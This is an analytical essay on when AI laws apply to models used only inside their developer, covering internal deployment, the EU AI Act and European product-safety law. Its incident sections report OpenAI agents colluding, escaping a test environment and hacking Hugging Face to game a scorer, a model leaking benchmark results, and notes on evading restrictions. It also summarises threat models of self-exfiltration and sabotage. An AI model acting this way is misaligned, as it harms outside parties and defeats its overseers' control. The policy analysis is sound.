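# AI laws triggered by release, and models used only inside the company that built them

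## Legal triggers and the use of AI inside the company that built it

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) may require developers to assess a model's dangers, publish information about it or report accidents to a regulator. The event that starts such a duty is called its trigger. In many AI laws, the trigger is selling a model, supplying it to others or opening it to users. But developers also use models internally before releasing them, and they never release some models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, ask when legal obligations apply to internally used systems. They trace the difficulty to assumptions that AI law inherited from the regulation of ordinary products, namely that a company first builds a product and then sells it, and that the danger comes from use outside the company.

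### Where a trigger can sit

Lawmakers have four main places to put a trigger: training, internal use, release and harm.

In training, a developer adjusts a network's numerical values, called weights, until the network performs well on very large amounts of data. A law triggered at this point might require developers to notify an authority before any training run above a set amount of computation. This duty would cover every large model, including one that nobody uses, but it would begin before anyone had measured what the model can do. Developers can still get some evidence of a model's abilities during training. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's public report on the model's abilities and safety tests, says that early signs during training already pointed to very strong general capabilities.

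Internal use begins when a developer's own staff or software start using the model, and that moment can be hard to date. Anthropic can date it for Mythos Preview, whose first early version reached staff on 24 February 2026, because it held a 24-hour review beforehand to gain assurance that the model would not damage the internal systems it touched. It had not held such a review for any earlier model. The company's account of one of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, contains no such date. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, quotes Anthropic's statement that it put several snapshots (saved versions of a model still in training) into provisional internal use, with wider uptake over time. Kwon and Casper describe this gradual pattern as typical. An internal system has no customers who need a stable version, so its developer can keep changing it without ever having a launch.

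Release means making a model or system available to anyone outside the developer, whether the general public or a few chosen partners. It produces evidence that a regulator can find without the company's help, such as press coverage, user complaints and tests by independent researchers.

The last trigger is harm. A duty to pay compensation arises once somebody has suffered a loss, in principle even if the developer never released the model. Duties to report accidents similarly arise only once something has gone wrong.

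Mythos Preview shows how the choice of trigger affects when a legal duty begins. Anthropic opened the model to its staff on 24 February, announced access for selected partners on 7 April and decided against general availability. A law requiring a written safety assessment would have applied from February if internal use triggered it, or about six weeks later if release did. If only general sale counted as release, neither date would have triggered the requirement.

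A trigger determines when a duty begins, but the duty can also cover earlier events. A law triggered by release can require the developer to account for the preceding months of training. Pistillo warns against confusing the question of whether a law covers a model that stays inside the company with the question of what a law requires for the period before a model's release.

### Models, systems and what counts as internal

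An AI model is the trained network itself. An AI system is the model plus the software, tools and permissions that let it act. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They count the instructions given to a model and the databases it can search as parts of the system, because these strongly influence what it can do. One model can therefore be used in several systems. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of a single new language model. The difference between configurations can be large when one is used only inside the company. A chatbot for customers cannot run code on the developer's servers, as Kwon and Casper point out, while an internal research system may be able to do that and also launch training runs.

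Internal use, which many writers call internal deployment, is use of a model or system only by the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues define it this way, and Kwon and Casper follow them. They add that the system must be working and producing value, which separates internal use from development, when engineers are still building it.

Some definitions of internal deployment include models that are also available to the public. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define it as the use of any model, public or not, for "privileged tasks". These are tasks that materially shape the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. They suggest the separate name "unreleased models" for those that the developer keeps to itself,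 or nearly so. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, include released models only when the internal copy has greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters than the public one.

These broader definitions suit a reporting scheme, because a sabotaged training run is just as bad whether or not the model that sabotaged it is on public sale. The narrow definition isolates the hard case for deciding when duties begin, which is a model that only staff can use and that has not triggered any duty tied to release. A model already on sale has triggered those duties, whatever else its developer does with it.

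The narrow definition leaves unclear whether outside testing counts as a release. Anthropic gave external groups, including government organisations, access to Mythos Preview so they could evaluate it for dangerous capabilities. Under Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney's definition, which Pistillo quotes, a model is still internal if a few external experts have access to it. A strict reading of "anyone outside the developer" would count the same access as a release.

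### What developers do with unreleased models

Much of the work AI does inside these companies is programming. Stix and colleagues cite Google's use of AI for more than a quarter of its new code in 2024. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper cited a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. Neither figure separates released from unreleased models, so they indicate how much developers rely on AI but give little indication of which models they use. Meta's TestGen-LLM is one clear example of an internal tool. Meta used it on the code of Instagram and Facebook and, according to Stix and colleagues, used it only internally.

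Developers also use models to build other models. OpenAI has said that its research team used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, and Anthropic has said that its staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of that model's own development. Charnock and colleagues cite both statements. Anthropic also trained Mythos Preview partly on synthetic data that other models had generated. In May 2026, Pistillo did not think it feasible to automate the whole research process, but found models increasingly able to handle its longer and more complex tasks.

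Developers also test models without the safeguards that customers get. They normally train a public model to refuse harmful requests, but inside the company they also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Testers want these because a refusal hides what the model could have done. Anthropic used a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos Preview in a trial that measured how much it helped people write virology protocols. Delaney and colleagues report that the comparison groups worked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with no AI.

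An internal model may therefore have weaker safeguards and deeper access to the company's code and computers than any customer's copy does. This combination is why researchers worry about theft, misuse and sabotage.

### How long models stay inside

In the best-known case, OpenAI kept GPT-4 for about six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration before its public launch in 2023. Stix and colleagues found a longer delay for Voice Engine, an OpenAI speech model finished in late 2022 and made available in early 2024. They also report an Anthropic employee's remark that the company had a model "as capable as ChatGPT" in May 2022, half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

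More recent periods of internal use look shorter, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. Delaney and colleagues give three weeks for GPT-5, but they concede in a note that this is only how long METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, had access before the launch. OpenAI's staff may have had the model for much longer. The record is better for Mythos Preview, which was announced at least six weeks after its first internal version. Pistillo adds Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to the list of models that their developers apparently used before release, but cannot say for how long. Nearly all of this evidence comes from what the companies chose to publish.

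METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 estimated that the most capable internal model was on average about two months ahead of the most capable public one. The estimate measures how far internal models lead, not how long each one stays internal, so some models could be released after a few weeks and others never.

Some developers may intend to keep their models internal. Stix and colleagues observe that Safe Superintelligence, which has announced a single goal and a single product, would presumably keep every earlier system to itself. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), an interview study, offers some evidence of a wider shift. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the point, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. Twenty interviews are weak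 evidence for a forecast, and other participants pointed to pressures to release, above all commercial ones. One interviewee described an arrangement that would satisfy both pressures. The company trains a large base model that it never releases, then distils it by training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate it, and sells these smaller models in regular public launches.

### Four cases

Laws that use different words for similar things are easier to compare when applied to the same facts. Of the four cases below, three are composites and the last closely resembles a real one.

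A model may harm people outside the company while it is still under evaluation, before its developer has offered it to customers or given it to staff for ordinary work. In 2026, models under test got out of their test environment and into another company's computers. A model in this position has not been released, and it is doubtful that it has been used internally in Kwon and Casper's sense, since it has not yet done any productive work.

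The staff assistant is a coding agent, a system that carries out programming tasks over many steps with its own access to files and tools. The developer's employees use it every day, and no customer has access to it. Some of those employees work in Dublin, so it is used partly inside the European Union. Pistillo mentions the same situation, in which developers open internal systems to staff in their EU offices. The Irish location is realistic, since Anthropic names an Irish company, Anthropic Ireland, Limited, as the provider of its general-purpose models in the European Economic Area.

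The research model never leaves the United States. American staff run it on American servers, where it designs experiments, writes training code and generates data. The developer uses the results to build a different model for a product sold in Europe. European customers never use the research model directly, though it may account for much of the product's quality. The distilled model that the interviewee described would be one example of this.

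The partner-only model goes to organisations that the developer has picked, under terms that limit what they may do with it. Anthropic released Mythos Preview this way because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. At launch, Anthropic named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms restricted them to cybersecurity work. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic put the initial group at roughly 50 and said it was adding about 150 more. Partner access is release in the sense defined above, although Charnock and colleagues called Mythos an "unreleased" model in the month it launched.

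Which of these four cases does each law reach, and from what moment?

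## The argument that release comes too late

A law triggered only by release applies to the partner-only model from the day the first partner gets access. It applies to the test model, the staff assistant and the research model only if their developer later opens them to outsiders, which may never happen. Critics think this leaves out the models that most need rules. They argue that developers use their most capable models internally first, with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, and that some of the worst harms need no outside user. If they are right, the danger starts before the law imposes any duties.

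METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticizes the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves, which concentrated on testing a model before releasing it to the public. METR compares this testing to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, where the main danger is to the customer. METR thinks the approach suits AI only if most of the risk comes from malicious customers or mass adoption. Legal duties triggered by release depend on the same assumption, so the criticism applies to them too.

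### Capable models start inside the company

Stix and colleagues base their case on the expectation that companies will use the most advanced future systems internally before anyone else gets them. The known delays before past releases, from a few weeks to more than a year, support this expectation. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, add that internal systems may be well ahead of public ones in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology, where the same ability can be used for good or harm.

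How much this matters depends on the size of internal models' lead over public ones, which METR put at about two months on average in May 2026. If the public can already buy a model that is nearly as good, the internal model's extra abilities add little danger, and the law already covers the public one. The argument is stronger for models that a developer never releases, because a release trigger never applies to them. One such model was behind most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

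### Fewer safeguards and wider permissions

In April 2025 Stix and colleagues still called this premise speculative. Kwon and Casper gave it more detail nine months later. Customers reach a model through an interface that limits, meters and logs their use. Inside the company, staff with the right permissions can rewrite the instructions that steer a model, adjust its behavioural guidelines or connect it to other tools. An employee could make the system cause harm, either deliberately or by accident through badly written instructions.

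Developers accept this because they control the computers and their users are employees, not strangers. That reasoning assumes the main risk comes from the person using the model, but Kwon and Casper also warned that several AI systems working together with little human supervision could behave in ways that none of them would alone. Six months later, OpenAI's agents did something close to that, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

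### Harms that need no outside user

METR's first example is theft. A company can remove the risk posed by customers by withdrawing a model, and the risk posed by staff by stopping internal use, but neither step removes the risk of theft, because the weights are still on its computers. Acharya and Delaney expect sophisticated attackers, including nation states, to target internal models, and think the industry's current security is probably too weak to stop them. The risk of theft is an argument against using either release or internal use as the trigger, since a thief can take a model that nobody has yet used.

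An insider might also misuse a model. METR mentions employees with ideological or practical motives, and doubts that society wants a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems. *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, a Transformer news article about the events of July 2026, describes a hypothetical insider who removes a model's safety filters and has it organise a large cyberattack. The incidents that OpenAI disclosed that month involved neither a thief nor a malicious employee, so the case for both dangers still rests on what such people could do with a model.

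METR's third worry is an AI agent that pursues goals nobody gave it. Such an agent might sabotage research, copy its own weights to computers outside the company's control, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. METR thought this could happen even during training. Acharya and Delaney describe similar scenarios, including a model that runs unauthorised copies of itself on the company's servers and one that corrupts the development of its successors. Transformer points out that this last kind of sabotage could be slightly altered numbers or a few misleading leads. Researchers would struggle to notice it because they do not know in advance what an experiment ought to find.

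AI could also speed up AI research out of public view, even if nobody stole or misused the model and it did exactly what its developer asked. Stix and colleagues fear that a company could gather a great deal of power this way before anyone outside noticed. Kwon and Casper call internal use "upstream" of release, because how a company uses its best models internally determines which products exist later, and how soon. A regulator that looks only at the product sold in Europe never sees the research model that helped to build it.

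Of all the harms on the list, a hidden speed-up of this kind has the least evidence behind it, and no incident in 2026 shows one. What the public knows about automated research comes mostly from the companies' own announcements. Transformer reports that OpenAI disclosed a hundredfold increase, over six months, in the share of its computing power that goes to writing internal AI code, but that figure measures effort, not progress. An average lead of two months also does not suggest that any developer had pulled far ahead by May. Still, a successful secret speed-up would leave little evidence outside the company, so the lack of a known case proves little either way.

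### What the critics want instead

The critics conclude that some duties should begin before release. Toh (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, writes in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases. METR wants companies to at least test a model for dangerous capabilities before using it widely inside the company. It also wants them to secure a model's weights before building a more powerful one, and to publish how they manage risk even for models they keep to themselves. Delaney and colleagues propose that a developer write a risk report, including an argument that the model is safe to deploy, whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

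Several of these writers compare AI with fields where oversight starts early. METR notes that society requires strong security from people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology long before anyone uses the results. Kwon and Casper cite the inspectors the US nuclear regulator stations at power plants, and the trial plans drug companies must file with the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins.

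Release can still be a useful trigger. METR says testing before release is probably necessary because it can prevent customers from using a model for cybercrime or spreading knowledge of how to make weapons of mass destruction. So the argument supports adding earlier duties for some models, but it does not settle whether their benefit is worth the cost of enforcing them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

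The best-documented test of the argument came in July 2026, when OpenAI models under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that customers get. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, helped investigate the attack and puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share at roughly 5 per cent in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

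OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some of those may have no solution. Agents stuck on these exercises began looking for ways to cheat.

The first signs had appeared during training. In May, agents that should have worked separately began leaving messages for one another on an internal server, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed an agent doing this around that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI, responders traced the activity to the agents, but on-call staff advised the responders that they did not need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity disabled the server. OpenAI made repairs and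 restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

By the next day agents were again exchanging messages and reaching the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the full report on the outside investigation, states that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data.

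Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came three days later. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison highlights how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Its staff asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that it had already done so. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day.

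The victim found the attack before the developer did, even though the developer owned the agents, the servers and the records. Kwon and Casper had argued that outsiders get no sign of what internal systems are doing. In this case an outside company got one, because the agents broke into its computers.

Transformer contrasts AI with a carmaker whose employees wreck trucks inside a closed arena, where they can hurt only themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told the publication that the AI case is more like a new aircraft crashing during a test flight onto people who were not passengers. The research model had no customers, so rules designed to protect buyers would not have protected Hugging Face.

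METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. They had misunderstood the scorer, and the attack would not have improved their results. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This case is milder than the ones METR described in 2025, because the agents were still pursuing the score that OpenAI had set them. But they used methods that OpenAI had forbidden and harmed an outside party. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, while others refused.

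### How much the attack proves

The reported damage was limited. In updates to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data, and that it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. It also reported no effect on its own customers' data. But the agents had gained administrator-level control over one connected group of Hugging Face's servers, and later over a research cluster at OpenAI itself.

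Most of these facts come from the company that caused the accident. METR and Redwood sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. They read about 1,300 transcripts but had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI chose which period they would examine and could redact non-public information. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the period was 7 to 13 July. METR gives the start as 26 June but says nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The inquiry left out the events in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems and the extent of the security damage. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

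The attack strongly supports the premise about safeguards. OpenAI later built a test of how prone a model is to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. OpenAI ran the test itself, after the attack and on one kind of task, but a difference that large suggests that leaving out the customer safeguards mattered a great deal.

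The attack is weaker evidence about routine staff use, because OpenAI, at least, protected its internal coding agents better than the model it was testing. It had already been monitoring the agents' reasoning in a large majority of cases, but had not extended the monitoring to these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

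If the law aims to protect outsiders like Hugging Face, replacing release with internal use as the trigger could still make duties begin too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, which may not count as internal use. Some of the earlier misconduct happened in training. On 26 May, agents in a separate training job used exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack.

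An earlier trigger might not have prevented the attack either. OpenAI's staff had relevant information in May and June, and the company concedes that some early signals should have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on that failure. If the law had required an assessment of the model before testing, the assessment might not have predicted any of this. A duty to decide in advance who can stop a run, and on what evidence, seems more useful. OpenAI has since begun writing such rules for itself. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

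### Other incidents of 2026

OpenAI disclosed another incident on 20 July, the day before it acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face. Transformer reports that an unreleased model, which had drawn attention in May for its mathematical results, had been told to keep some benchmark results private. It got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The leak exposed OpenAI's own information, and the article reports no outside victim. OpenAI logged examples of misbehaviour and withdrew the model, then returned it to internal use with better safeguards. The public learned of the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

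This case is closer to the staff assistant, because OpenAI's staff were evidently relying on the model. An employee who posts under the name Roon called it a "well loved system" and said that withdrawing it had slowed the company's internal work. The misconduct that Transformer describes, however, concerned a benchmark. The article also cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI model in internal use had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's restrictions. Neither episode shows a model harming an outsider during ordinary staff work.

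The evidence on other developers is thinner. According to METR, cited in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic had reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR had also documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, presumably including Google and Meta, in its *Frontier Risk Report*. Those numbers suggest that such behaviour is not peculiar to OpenAI. They do not establish that an unreleased model at Google or Meta harmed anyone outside the company, and a count of incidents does not show how serious each one was.

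METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. For now, companies can choose whether to do this, and Transformer reports doubts that the state laws would have required OpenAI to report even the attack on Hugging Face. METR took no payment for its inquiry, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It stands by its findings but acknowledges that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

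## Why European product-safety law starts at the market

The EU AI Act takes its triggers from European laws on goods such as toys, lifts and pressure vessels. Most of these laws begin to apply when a maker first supplies a finished product to someone else, because their purpose was to let goods cross borders and because of the treaty article they rest on. Some also cover products that a company makes for its own use.

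### Rules for trade between countries

Until the mid-1980s the European Community, the EU's predecessor, tried to remove trade barriers by adopting detailed technical rules for one kind of product after another. The European Commission calls this the Old Approach in its manual on interpreting EU product law, *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), and attributes the level of detail to national authorities' lack of confidence in businesses on health and safety. Every member state had to agree to each text. The British minister Paul Channon called progress "disappointingly slow" in a written answer recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 27 March 1985 vol 76 cc220-1W* (1985).

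A 1979 ruling by the Court of Justice suggested a solution. Germany had barred an importer from selling Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur, because it contained too little alcohol. The Court ruled that a product lawfully on sale in one member state should in principle move freely through the others. A state could block it only to protect a legitimate public interest, and only by proportionate means. If only an essential requirement could justify a ban, European law needed to harmonise only those requirements.

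The Council of the European Communities adopted this idea, the New Approach, in its *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985), citing an urgent need to deal with technical barriers to trade. Under the New Approach, a law sets the essential requirements and European standards bodies work out the technical detail. Authorities presume that a product meets the requirements if its maker followed the standards. A maker may use other methods, but must then prove that the product meets the requirements. The EU later adopted only about 27 such directives, compared with some 700 traditional ones, but a single New Approach directive could cover a whole industry.

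The treaties changed at about the same time. In December 1985 Europe's leaders agreed to define the internal market as an area without internal frontiers in which goods, persons, services and capital can move freely (CVCE, *Texts resulting from the European Council in Luxembourg (2-3 December 1985)*, 1985). The Single European Act that followed gave the Community a new power to harmonise national laws for the sake of this market. After two renumberings, that power is now Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

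### The frameworks of 2008 and 2019

By 2008 the directives had inconsistent definitions and procedures, so the EU adopted two instruments to align them. Regulation 765/2008 contained binding rules on market surveillance, the CE marking (the maker's sign that a product complies) and the accreditation of the bodies that test products. The European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) is a template that the EU institutions have committed to using when they write product legislation. It does not bind companies directly.

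The template defines "making available on the market" as any supply of a product for distribution, consumption or use on the market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. "Placing on the market" is the first making available. The template does not define "putting into service", so a law built from it alone would have no trigger for a product that never leaves its maker. Legislators who want one have to add it.

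The 2008 reform gave more weight to what happens after the first supply, including checks by authorities throughout a product's life. Regulation 2019/1020, on market surveillance, strengthened those checks, especially for online sales, and covers 70 EU laws. Under its consolidated text (European Union, 2024), a product presents a risk if it could harm consumers, workers, the environment, public security or other interests that the relevant law protects. Most of the harms that worry critics of internal AI use would fit that list. But both reforms expanded what the law does after the first supply, such as recalls and inspections, and neither made a maker's duties start earlier.

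### One machine in three situations

Suppose a company in Germany builds an industrial press. When its duties begin depends on what it does with the press.

If the press is for a customer, the company places it on the market when, with manufacture complete, it first offers or agrees to transfer ownership, possession or another property right. The European Commission counts loans, leases and gifts as well as sales, and does not require physical delivery. One customer is enough. An agreement to build a press to the customer's specifications does not count while the press is unfinished. Before it places the press on the market, the company must design it to meet the essential requirements, assess its risks, compile the technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE marking.

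If the company builds the press for its own factory, it supplies the press to nobody and so does not place it on the market. Many product laws would then not apply. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, treats the company as a manufacturer and requires the press to comply before the company puts it into service. According to the Commission's guide, a product is put into service when the end user first uses it in the Union for its intended purpose. If an employer provides a product for its employees, it is put into service when they first use it.

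The staff assistant is the most similar of the four AI cases to this press. The research model is more like a press that the company runs in Ohio to make parts for sale in Germany. Nobody supplies or uses that press in the Union, so neither trigger applies, and European authorities can check only the parts.

While the press is a prototype, the company can send it elsewhere for testing without placing it on the market, because the Commission treats pre-production units as still in manufacture. The company may also demonstrate the prototype at a trade fair, but only if a sign explains that the press does not yet comply, and expert operators keep it under complete control and limit the public's contact with it. Test runs in the company's own hall probably don't count as putting the press into service, since a press is meant to shape metal, not to undergo tests. That argument would weaken once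 the prototype was making parts for customers.

These allowances assume that people can contain an unfinished product. A recital of the Machinery Regulation justifies displaying non-compliant machines at fairs on the ground that this presents no safety risk. That is reasonable for a press with trained operators. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also being tested, but their test environment did not contain them.

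### The staff computers

In its guide, the European Commission says that products manufactured for one's own use are not normally placed on the market unless the relevant law covers own use. But in one of the guide's examples, a European maker of personal computers gives some of the computers it makes to its employees on 1 February 2019, and the Commission concludes that the maker placed those computers on the market that day. Cooley's *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022), a law firm's commentary, points out that the two passages appear to conflict.

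The company's sales of the same model elsewhere do not explain the difference, because the guide applies the concept to each individual item. It may matter that an employee takes possession of a computer, while a worker who operates a press does not take possession of it. The guide requires a transfer between two or more persons, and an employer and an employee are two persons. But the Commission does not give this explanation, and it is uncertain how it would apply to a coding agent that staff use through the company's network.

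The example is not legally binding. The Commission acknowledges that only the laws themselves bind companies and that the Court of Justice has the final say on what they mean. Noerr, another law firm, has criticised the Commission for using the guide to claim legislative powers it lacks, for instance in how it interprets "placing on the market" for online trade. Still, Cooley notes that the authorities who check products rely heavily on the guide, so a company that gives its own products to staff would be unwise to ignore the example.

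### Why the market is the hinge

A law based on Article 114 must genuinely aim to improve the internal market, so the article does not give the EU a general power to make things safe. The Court of Justice applied this test in 2000, when it annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising. It held that differences between national rules are not enough by themselves to justify such a law. A duty that begins when goods enter the market is obviously connected with trade, but the connection is harder to show for a machine that its maker never sells.

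The Machinery Regulation also rests on Article 114, yet it covers machines that companies build for their own use. One plausible justification is that a factory could otherwise gain a competitive advantage by building its own machines to avoid paying for safety. Article 114 therefore helps explain why European lawmakers usually start at the market, but it does not require them to.

In return for meeting the New Approach's essential requirements, a maker could sell its product throughout the Community, and member states gave up the right to keep it out. A company that makes something for its own use gains little from this, because its product may never cross a border and so may never face the barriers the law was meant to remove.

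There is a practical reason too. A finished product has a fixed form, and an inspector can compare it with the rules in force on a known date. Internal AI systems often have neither a fixed form nor a launch date. Product law has an answer for changes that come after the first supply. The European Commission treats a software update as creating a new product if it meets three conditions:

- it changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee;
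- it changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk;
- the maker then makes the product available, or puts it into service where the law covers that.

This test could suit a model that its developer updates every few weeks, but applying it requires an initial risk assessment for comparison. A developer that had no earlier duty to write one may not have done so.

Product law could also stop at the end user because other rules cover how products are used. Member states may regulate how people install and use products, as long as they do not demand changes to a compliant product. Employers must make sure that work equipment is safe. These rules would protect a worker using a press from injury whether or not the manufacturer had placed the machine on the market. They are less useful against the dangers of an internal AI agent, because workplace-safety law protects the developer's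 employees but not outsiders.

### Own use in other product laws

According to the Commission's guide, the rules for measuring instruments, equipment for explosive atmospheres and explosives for civil uses, like those for machinery, also cover products a company makes for its own use. The reason seems clear for machinery, since a badly guarded press can crush a hand whether the factory bought it or built it, and the recitals of the Machinery Regulation mention the social cost of the many accidents that machines cause.

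Hospitals that make their own devices, such as an implant for a patient whose anatomy no commercial product fits, face lighter rules. Under the EU's 2017 medical devices regulation, a device that a health institution makes and uses itself counts as put into service. As adopted, the regulation exempts such devices from most of its requirements, but not from the general ones on safety and performance. The hospital must not transfer the device to another legal entity. It must also work under an appropriate quality management system, document why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs, and publish a declaration about the devices it makes. The exemption does not cover production on an industrial scale.

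The General Product Safety Regulation of 2023, like its predecessor, focuses on non-food consumer products that have no specific EU safety law. It applies to items that a business supplies or makes available and that are meant for consumers or likely to reach them. According to European Commission guidelines, its duties fall on the businesses in the supply chain. The regulation has no rule for products that a company makes for its own use. A company that builds a tool for its own staff has no duties under it, because the tool has no supply chain and no consumers.

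European law thus treats a product that stays with its maker in three ways. Factory machines are subject to the full duties at first use, hospital devices to reduced duties with conditions, and consumer products to none. The hospital rules may be the most interesting precedent for AI. They leave room for institutions that have good reasons to build something for themselves, but still require safety, documentation and some public disclosure, and they stop applying when the device goes to somebody else. The comparison is limited because a hospital device usually endangers the patient who receives it, whereas an internal AI agent can harm people who have no connection with its developer.

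### How the AI Act took over this vocabulary

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with Article 114 as its main legal basis. The proposal copied the template's definitions of making available and placing on the market, replacing "product" with "AI system". Like the machinery rules and unlike the consumer rules, it also covered putting into service, which it defined to include supplying a system for the provider's own use. A company that built a high-risk system, such as software to rank job applicants, would therefore have duties even if it used the system only for its own recruitment.

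The proposal dealt with AI systems and the purposes they serve, with no separate duties for the large models on which many systems depend. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, describes the final law as a shift from earlier drafts that looked only at end uses. In December 2022 the Council added general-purpose AI systems to its version. In June 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, the European Parliament added "foundation models", large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Under Parliament's text, a provider had to meet a set of requirements before making such a model available on the market or putting it into service.

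The scope article of the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 keeps both triggers for AI systems but names only placing on the market for general-purpose models. Parliament's version had included a second trigger for models, so legislators had considered one. Its absence from the final Act does not show that they rejected internal use as such, because the negotiators replaced the whole provision, including the term "foundation model". Pistillo treats the Act's coverage of internal use as an open question, since other articles and the recitals also bear on it.

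As Teichmann recounts, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the proposed AI Act's product-safety orientation in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). One of their concerns was that the Act, as a harmonising law, could stop member states from passing their own AI rules. This matters for AI systems used only inside a company, because national law can govern ordinary products after the sale, or where there is no sale. If the AI Act imposed no duties on an internal system and also prevented member states from adding them, the gap would be harder to fill than it is for an ordinary product. Whether the Act would do this depends on how courts read its scope.

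Teichmann views the result more favourably. He calls the Act a hybrid that combines product-safety regulation with protection of fundamental rights, and argues that the market triggers place duties on whoever effectively controls an AI system's entry into the European market or its use there. He compares model developers with manufacturers, who bear the main duties in product law because they control the design. Developers choose a model's architecture, training data and built-in safety mechanisms, so he thinks they should have to document the model and reduce its risks before release.

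This is a good argument about who should bear the duties but a weaker one about when they should begin. A developer that keeps a model to itself controls the design, the computers it runs on and everyone with access to it, which is more control than the maker of a press has after selling it. If control justifies responsibility, the developer's responsibility ought to be greatest before release, when no market-based trigger has yet applied.

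## AI systems used only by their maker under the EU AI Act

A company that builds an AI system and keeps it for itself can come under the EU AI Act in several ways, but may have very few obligations. Article 2 defines whom the Act covers, and other articles set out what they must do. According to the text reproduced in *Article 2 Scope* (2024), the Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service in the Union, wherever the providers are based. It also applies to deployers established or located in the Union, and to providers and deployers based elsewhere if people in the Union use their system's output. General-purpose models have a separate trigger, and the Act exempts some research.

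### Own use in the Union

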